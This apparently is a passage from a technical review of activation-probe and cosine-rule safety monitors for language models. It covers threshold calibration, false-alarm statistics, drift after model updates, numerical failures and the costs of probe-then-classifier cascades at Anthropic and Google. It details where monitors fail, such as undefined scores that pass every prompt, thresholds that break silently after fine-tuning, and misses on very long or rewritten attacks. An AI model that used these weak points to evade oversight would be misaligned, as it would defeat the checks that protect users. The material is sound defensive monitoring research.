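A small difference in AUROC can hide a larger one at strict thresholds. Sim and Park (2026) found this in *Geometry-Lite* when they combined evidence from several layers. Their monitor, also called Geometry-Lite, scores a prompt at every layer by its distances to the two class means, by its cosine distances to the nearest training examples of each class, and with a logistic regression. It summarises these scores in 39 numbers and fits a final logistic regression to them. The table shows averages over nine models with 1 to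 70 billion parameters. The prompts come from seven safety collections, and the last column covers only the three hardest collections.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 3% | Caught at 1% | Caught at 1%, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 56.4% | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.911 | 57.4% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 18.8% |
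| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.954 | 74.7% | 64.1% | 38.5% | 18.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 20.6% |

Geometry-Lite's AUROC is only 0.014 higher than that of the best single layer, but it catches 7.9 percentage points more harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 3%. At a false-positive rate of 1% on the hard prompts, the gain almost disappears, and every monitor misses about four fifths of the harmful prompts.

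The ranking of methods also changed when the test prompts came from a collection left out of the monitor's training data. Sim and Park held out each of the three hard collections in turn and tested versions of Geometry-Lite at a false-positive rate of 5%. The version that used only distances to class means caught 37.5% of harmful prompts, the version that used only logistic regression caught 33.8%, and the full version caught 29.1%. Logistic regression separated the classes 2.7 times as widely as the class means did on the training collections, but slightly less widely than they did on the held-out collections. The advantage of fitted weights at a strict threshold may therefore be limited to prompts like those in the training data.

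Training a monitor for a high AUROC can conflict with training it for the threshold it will use. Gao took a monitor that predicts refusals and retrained it to perform well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

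### Four ways to set the cutoff

A fixed cutoff of zero requires no extra data. But for a probe trained on a balanced set, a score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability that a prompt is harmful only if half the prompts in the traffic are harmful. Latent Guard's zero does not correspond to a 50% probability even in such traffic, and the false-positive rate at that cutoff varied widely between models.

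Another option is to choose the cutoff with the best F1 score on labelled prompts, as CAST does. A cutoff chosen this way on a balanced set raises far too many alarms in real traffic. With Gaussian scores and an AUROC of 0.99, the best F1 on a balanced set is about 0.95, at a cutoff that catches about 95% of harmful prompts and flags about 5% of harmless ones. In the million prompts described above, that cutoff would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and raise about 50,000 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.004. The cutoff with the best F1 on that traffic would catch about 26 harmful prompts and raise about 43 false alarms.

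The operator can also set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on harmless traffic, such as the score that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. This sets the false-positive rate directly, requires no harmful examples, and works equally well for cosines and probe scores. However, measuring how much harm the monitor catches still requires harmful prompts.

Ordinary traffic can stand in for harmless traffic if harmful prompts are much rarer than the target false-positive rate. In a sample of a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, a threshold that flags 0.1% will flag 1,000 prompts, of which at most 100 are harmful. At a target of 0.01%, the harmful prompts could account for all 100 flags, so the operator would have to remove them before setting the threshold.

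The fourth option is to convert scores into calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, one in five prompts given a 20% probability of being harmful are harmful. The operator can then weigh the benefit of catching a harmful prompt, b, against the damage done by a false alarm, c. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability is above c / (b + c), which is about 1% if one catch makes up for 100 false alarms.

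Cosine scores can also be calibrated by a logistic regression with the cosine as its only input, which fits a slope and an offset that turn each score into a probability. If the slope is positive, calibration does not change how the monitor ranks the prompts.

A classifier calibrated on a balanced set also needs a correction for the base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the operator subtracts the natural logarithm of 9,999, about 9.2, from the logistic score. A score that meant a probability of one half on the balanced set now means 0.01%. The correction assumes that only the share of harmful prompts has changed, and that harmful and harmless prompts still look as they did in the calibration data. Few calibration examples have scores as high as 9.2, so the probabilities are least certain for the prompts most likely to be harmful.

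### How many harmless prompts a threshold needs

A monitor with a false-positive rate of p will flag none of n harmless test prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. An operator who sees no false alarms in n harmless prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 harmless prompts without a false alarm, while 0.1% requires about 3,000 and 0.01% about 30,000.

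Even a test on 10,000 harmless prompts leaves considerable uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If ten of those prompts trigger alarms, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Over a million harmless prompts, that range corresponds to about 500 to 1,800 false alarms.

Cosine rules and trained probes need the same number of harmless prompts to confirm an equally strict threshold, because the calculation depends only on how many of those prompts exceed the cutoff. A direction that can be found with only 50 labelled examples still needs thousands of harmless prompts to confirm a strict threshold. If almost all the traffic is harmless, though, a reviewer only has to label the flagged prompts, about ten in 10,000 at a flag rate of 0.1%.

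Estimating a monitor's true-positive rate requires harmful prompts, which are harder to collect than harmless ones. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate is about 71% to 87%.

A threshold chosen as a quantile is also uncertain, because it depends on a few high-scoring prompts. Gao therefore chooses a stricter cutoff than the sample quantile. If T is the r-th highest score among m independent harmless cases, then with 95% confidence, the share of new harmless cases that exceed T is at most the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Gao takes the largest r that keeps this bound within the permitted rate. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% limit, the cutoff is the second-highest score, while the plain quantile would be around the fifth-highest.

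Even the highest score is a safe enough cutoff only if

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

This gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used business software through a web browser, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for the procedure to set a threshold at either 5% or 10%. The monitor then had zero false alarms only because it could not raise any alarm.

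Calibrating on too few harmless cases can also reduce detection. Gao's monitor for high-stakes inputs, which combined activations with text features, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64.2% of those inputs with a false-positive limit of 5%. It was calibrated on 69 harmless cases, so the cutoff had to be the highest harmless score, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. More calibration data would have allowed a looser cutoff. A text-only monitor with the same limit caught 37.8%, so activations were still useful in this test.

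The cases also have to be independent and match what the operator counts as one false alarm. An agent may trigger several checks during one task. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Checks within a task are usually correlated, which can make the increase smaller, so the operator should calibrate on the highest score in each task.

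None of these guarantees apply if new traffic differs from the calibration data. In Gao's test of agents that read malicious instructions, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 14 of 75 (18.7%). If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The more likely explanation is that the two sets differed.

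### When the model changes

Operators regularly replace or modify the models they monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The updates were mainly quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and training run.

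| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC afterwards below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The frequency of large drops also varied by monitored property. It was 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for a monitor trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

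Tsatsos found much smaller changes in AUROC after heavier retraining. He applied the probes from his four base models to each model's chat version and to a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The difference-of-means direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A large rotation can be harmless because a linear probe responds only to changes along its own weights. If the successor's classes formed round Gaussian clouds and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle, about 87% for a 30° rotation. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the cosine would predict in all four families. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing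 the probe.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. For example, Duan read activations from only the last token, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight, and neither tested the other's choice.

#### A stable AUROC with a broken threshold

Even when the ranking survives, the threshold may not. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained logistic regression probes and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed while updating the model. Four of their tests show the range of results:

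| Update | AUROC | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base versions | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.987 → 0.987 | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% |

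The ratios are averages over 1,000 ways of splitting the harmless prompts. In the first Mistral update, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second, it fell so far that the monitor missed most of the harmful prompts. An operator who tracked only the AUROC would have noticed neither problem.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 tests in the first phase, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second phase, which mostly compared successive chat versions and training steps, it at least doubled in 2 of the 9 tests and fell by more than half in 1. The phases also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Thresholds set at 5% were more stable, with the rate at least doubling in 5 of the 18 tests.

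Changes in the mean and spread of the scores explain most of these results. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.3, it flags 8%. If harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way, the order of all the scores stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Shire and Kim calculated the new false-positive rate from the new mean and standard deviation alone. The change they calculated was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73% when they accounted only for the shift in the mean.

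Cosine rules can have the same problem because an update can shift and stretch cosines too, though Shire and Kim did not test a cosine rule. Tsatsos kept his probes' default cutoff of zero, and the share of alarming but harmless prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% in the base models to 38–68% in the reasoning models.

A threshold can become less reliable after safety fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. A probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca.

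### Which repairs need new labels

A simple way to check a threshold after a model update is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score above the old threshold. Across many layers and the updates in the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim found that this count identified 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on changes in AUROC identified only 1.9%. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. Comparing the two models' activations was also unreliable. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, a common similarity measure stayed above 0.99 at every layer, but the false-positive rate tripled.

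Most repairs also work without new labels:

| Repair | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | stored harmless prompts | returns the false-positive rate to its target |
| Keep the threshold at the same rank in traffic | unlabelled traffic from before and after the update | works if the share of harmful prompts has not changed |
| Map new activations onto old ones | unlabelled prompts run through both models | restores the ranking, but often not the false-positive rate |
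| Recompute the class means or refit the weights | the original labelled prompts | adapts the direction to the new model, which then needs a new threshold |

Resetting the threshold is the most direct way to fix false alarms. In all nine tests of the first phase, resetting it with 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Individual thresholds vary more than these averages suggest, and one set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores has a true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because a few harmful ones among them can raise the new threshold so much that the monitor misses most harm.

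Using live traffic is riskier. Keeping the threshold at the same rank makes the monitor less sensitive when harmful prompts become more common. When their share rose from 1% to 5% after the update, this method reduced detection to between 21% and 32%. Re-estimating the means and standard deviations used to standardise activations also failed on live traffic, producing 5 to 24 times the intended number of false alarms. It worked much better on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, like the one used to train the probe.

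Duan's preferred repair is to run the same prompts through both models and fit a matrix that converts the new model's activations into the old model's. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's test, although a case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that a matrix fitted by ridge regression left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests, and a matrix limited to rotations and reflections did so in 13. An operator who uses this repair should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

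If the map is not enough, the builder can refit the probe. Duan found that across 42 cases, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the model usually still encoded the information. Neither refitting the probe nor recomputing the class means for a cosine rule requires new labels if the builder has kept the original prompts and the labels describe the prompts themselves, because a harmful request remains harmful whichever model processes it. A probe based on angles to anchor examples can keep its weights but needs a threshold for the new model.

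The operator needs new labels when the old ones describe the model's behaviour, because a label for whether one model refused or lied may be wrong for its successor. Latent Guard's published recipe depends partly on such labels. The operator also needs new labels when the traffic contains kinds of harm that the old examples do not cover.

### Numerical differences between runs

Scores can change slightly even when the model and prompt stay the same. Graphics processors round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the number format and on the batch size, which is how many requests the processor handles together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. He varied the batch size from 4 to 16 and used the float32, float16 and bfloat16 formats.

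When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their decisions changed between runs, or about 1 in 1,300. Differences were larger when they read text that the model had generated:

| Token read by the probe | Decisions that changed | When the sampled tokens matched | When they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
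| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changes happened because the model wrote different text. A tiny rounding difference can change the next word, and everything after it may change too. With bfloat16, a different batch size led to a different token at position 20 in 25% of cases. With float32, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 decisions tested.

Of the individual decisions, 2.76% changed, but overall accuracy at the 20th token moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because changes in both directions were about equally common. The AUROC also barely moved. A reviewer who reruns a conversation may not reproduce the alarm, so the monitor should save the original text and score.

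Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, and he expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they use strict thresholds on harder prompts. Hardware changes may matter less. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, and the probes' average false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

Changing the number format can also make a monitor fail completely. In float16, the activations of Gemma-3-4B became too large to represent, and every value from the middle layer onwards was undefined. In most programming languages, checking whether an undefined number is above a threshold returns "false". A monitor that flags only high scores would then let every prompt through, so it should treat an undefined score as an error.

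## What trained probes cost in deployed systems

A trained probe takes more work to build than a cosine rule, but neither adds a noticeable amount of computation when the model runs. A linear probe needs about 2d arithmetic operations to score an activation with d coordinates. A cosine rule needs about 4d because it also computes the activation's length. In Llama-3.3-70B, where d is 8,192, that is about 16,000 operations per token for the probe and 33,000 for the cosine rule. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the model itself performs about 140 billion operations per token. Monitoring with a separate language model of 8 billion parameters would take about 16 billion, a million times as many as the probe, which is the difference of six orders of magnitude that they report.

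A linear probe needs little computation even when it reads every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude developer Anthropic, estimates 377,000 operations per token for a linear probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This estimate assumes 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376 coordinates for the same model, which would raise the total to about 667,000 operations. A monitor with 4 billion parameters would need 12,000 times as many operations as this higher figure.

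Attention pooling is also cheap, although it might seem to require a new weighted average over the whole text after each token. Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor can update the old average A instead:

A_new = A + β (v · x − A), where β = e^(q · x) / Z

Here x is the new token's activation, and Z is the sum of e^(q · x) over all tokens so far, including the new one. The monitor stores only two numbers, A and the logarithm of Z, and can discard each activation after using it.

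### What the builder pays for

The extra cost of a trained probe comes mostly before deployment.

| Item | Trained linear probe | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts | hundreds to thousands | tens to hundreds for a class mean |
| Stored activations | one vector per prompt, or one per token if pooling is learned | none for class means, only running sums |
| Fitting | an optimisation run, repeated to choose layer and penalty | averages, sometimes with a search for settings |
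| Evaluation | held-out harmful prompts and many harmless ones | the same |
| Files for each model version | weights, offset, standardising constants, threshold | reference vectors, any centring mean, cutoff |
| After a model update | rerun the prompts, refit if necessary, reset the threshold | rerun the prompts, recompute the means if necessary, reset the cutoff |

McKenzie and colleagues give an unusually full account of what their probes required. GPT-4o generated their training set of about 8,000 examples in about three hours. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words to signal high stakes, so they had it invent pairs of situations first and then write messages to fit them. They also removed ambiguous examples and those containing the words that most strongly indicated the label. A classifier using only word counts still classified 88.9% of the training data correctly.

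GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and people checked 20 examples from each of the six test collections. They agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On one collection of multilingual prompts, these rates fell to 75% and 58%. Adding more automatic labels would not settle what "high-stakes" should mean in cases where people disagree.

McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing, which includes failed experiments and the language models they trained for comparison, but not the researchers' time. Training a probe took at most two hours on one GPU, and storing the 414 GB of datasets and saved activations cost less than $10 a month.

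Saved activations take up a lot of storage if the probe reads many layers. At two bytes per number, one layer's activation in Llama-3.3-70B takes 16 KB per token. For 8,000 prompts of 100 tokens, that comes to about 13 GB for one layer and about 1 TB for all 80. If the builder averages over tokens before saving, one layer takes only 131 MB. The number of layers explains why two developers disagree about saving activations. Kramár and colleagues, who read a single layer of Gemini, recommend saving them to disk. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues read every layer and found it faster to recompute activations during training than to move them in and out of storage.

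### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. Security experts collected and labelled the short attack prompts.

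Gemini users can also submit very long prompts. For the tests, Kramár and colleagues combined requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Of the probes below, only the one marked as such was trained on long prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
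| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
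| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same instruction | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

The combined error also covers tests not shown here. It averages the rates within each kind of mistake and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. An attention probe can therefore miss most long attacks and still have a fairly low combined error.

The mean fails on long prompts because it weights every token equally, so a 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. Learned attention has the same problem when prompts are long enough. If the attention score q · x is 10 for one important token and 0 for all the others, that token gets 96% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000.

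Taking the maximum score avoids dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. The linear probe that used the highest moving average of its scores flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that applies learned attention within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found another probe that performed about as well.

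Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Changing how the probe combined tokens avoided almost all of the extra cost.

The chosen probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in combined error at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. It did worse than Flash on attacks that a language model had rewritten, missing 42% of them compared with Flash's 21%.

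### Probes against retrained layers

Anthropic had a similar reason to look for cheaper monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard that uses separate language models to check inputs and outputs. The safeguard added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

In follow-up work the same year, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes with smaller language models trained as classifiers and with a copy of the main model's last layers, retrained to classify prompts. The copy reuses the earlier layers' computation and leaves the main model unchanged. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test set had about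 6,500 prompts, including 2,500 that had drawn harmful replies when people tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards in an earlier exercise.

They measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. For each monitor, the table gives the size of the separate classifier that performed equally well. It expresses both this size and the computation each monitor uses as shares of the main model's computation.

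| Monitor | Assumed cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | below a 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | between a 2% and a 9% classifier |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | between a 2% and a 9% classifier |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about equal to a 25% classifier |

The costs of the probes without a question and of the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's real dimensions confidential.

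The first two probes differ only in how they combine token scores when they are used. The moving average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. After a run of zeros, one token with a score of 0.9 raises it to 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.68, so a short run of suspicious tokens stands out even in a long prompt. The moving average improved on the mean without additional labels, and the builder of a cosine rule could pool its scores the same way. The Gemini results are a reason to check for false alarms on long harmless prompts first.

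Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. Some small classifiers beat the retrained layers on data like the training set but did no better on the test set, so a builder who compared them only on familiar data could have picked the wrong monitor. Cunningham and colleagues did not test any of these monitors against people trying to evade them.

### What a cascade asks of its first stage

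In a cascade, a cheap monitor scores all the traffic and a more expensive one checks only the inputs that the first escalates. When harmful prompts are rare, the average cost per prompt is about

C₁ + f C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage escalates. With a probe as the first stage, C₁ is almost zero, so escalating 5% of traffic cuts the cost of the second monitor by a factor of about 20.

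In the earlier example of a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, the first stage catches 95 of the harmful prompts and escalates about 50,000 harmless ones. If the second stage flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 0.2% of the harmless ones, the system catches about 86 harmful prompts and raises about 100 false alarms instead of 50,000. The five harmful prompts that the first stage missed never reach the second stage, so it cannot catch them.

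The first stage therefore has to catch nearly all harmful prompts, but it can do so at a loose threshold. If scores in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, catching 95% requires the following AUROC:

| Harmless prompts the first stage may flag | AUROC needed | Reduction in second-stage cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9996 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 0.998 | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.99 | 20 times |
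| 20% | 0.96 | 5 times |
| 40% | 0.91 | 2.5 times |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first stage could operate at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. Probes too inaccurate to block replies are therefore still useful there, but the saving is modest.

The second stage is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. The harmless prompts it receives are the ones the probe scored as most harmful, and a monitor relying on the same cues would flag many of them again. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a language-model classifier's also detected more harmful exchanges than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers.

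Developers differ on which inputs to escalate. McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, escalating 40% of inputs worked as well as running that model alone on all of them. Half of their test inputs were high-stakes, so the probe was probably least certain near the median. In traffic where harm is rare, the input with the median score is almost certainly harmless, and McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this rule for deployment.

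Kramár and colleagues used a cascade that accepts the probe's decision when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower combined error than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In one place they report that 8% of prompts went to Flash, and in another about 3%. Either share would imply a cost above a fiftieth unless those prompts were shorter than average.

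### Whether a cosine rule could be the first stage

All four studies used trained probes, so the case for a cosine rule needs other evidence. On Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.65 at the last instruction token. Under the same Gaussian assumption, it would have to escalate about 86% of the harmless prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The trained probe, with an AUROC of 0.809, would have to escalate about 66%, so neither would save much on similar traffic.

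The false alarms of the difference-of-means score in *The Entanglement Wall* came mostly from legitimate work on dangerous topics, and most real traffic is easier to classify than that. If 2% of an operator's traffic were such work, and a rule flagged 90% of it and 1% of everything else, the rule would escalate about 2.8% of all traffic. That would be acceptable in a cascade, but not if the rule blocked replies.

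The first stage of a monitoring system can be little more than a topic detector. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a GPT-5 safeguard whose first tier, which OpenAI calls a fast classifier model, only determines whether content relates to biology. The quoted description does not mention activations, but a cosine rule could plausibly do a similar job if tests showed that it missed very few harmful prompts in the operator's own traffic. The tests would have to include long inputs and unfamiliar languages, where a direction derived from short English prompts may fail.

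### What developers disclose

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the fullest public description of a probe system tested on real traffic. A linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores the exchange continuously as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

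Training this probe required more than ordinary logistic regression, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe scores every token, and the opening of a harmful exchange may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 has about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −3, so training concentrates on passages that already score as harmful and gives little weight to the harmless opening. In harmless exchanges, the same weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms. Both changes improved detection, and using all layers worked better than using fewer. Training on more than a quarter of the available data did not improve detection further.

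They compared the complete system with three earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
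| Probe, then a language-model classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the probe. Moving from one classifier to two in sequence had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, mainly through a newer second-stage model and more efficient software. Replacing the first of the two with a probe cut it by a further factor of 8, which is consistent with the published figures. The first-stage language model had used 77% of the compute, and the share of traffic reaching the second stage fell from about 10% to 5.5%. That leaves 23% × 0.55, or about an eighth of the two-classifier system's compute.

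Refusals were slightly more common with the probe than in the two preceding systems. The lower failure rate is weak evidence of better detection because it reflects one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts by people whom Anthropic paid to get past the safeguards. At the previous system's rate, the expected number would have been 1.7, with about a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even this weak evidence took about 1,736 hours of testing and rewards of up to $35,000. A system built on a cosine rule would need the same kind of test.

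The production figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The paper does not give the thresholds or the size of the full training set. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 use the same two stages, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained language model checks what the probe flags. NeuralTrust's account is second-hand and includes no error rates.

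Google discloses less about its live system. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say which of the tested designs Google uses, where it set the thresholds, or what happens after a probe flags something. Neither they nor Anthropic's researchers report what share of the harmful prompts in real traffic their probes catch. Measuring that share would require labeling a large sample of the traffic the probes let through.
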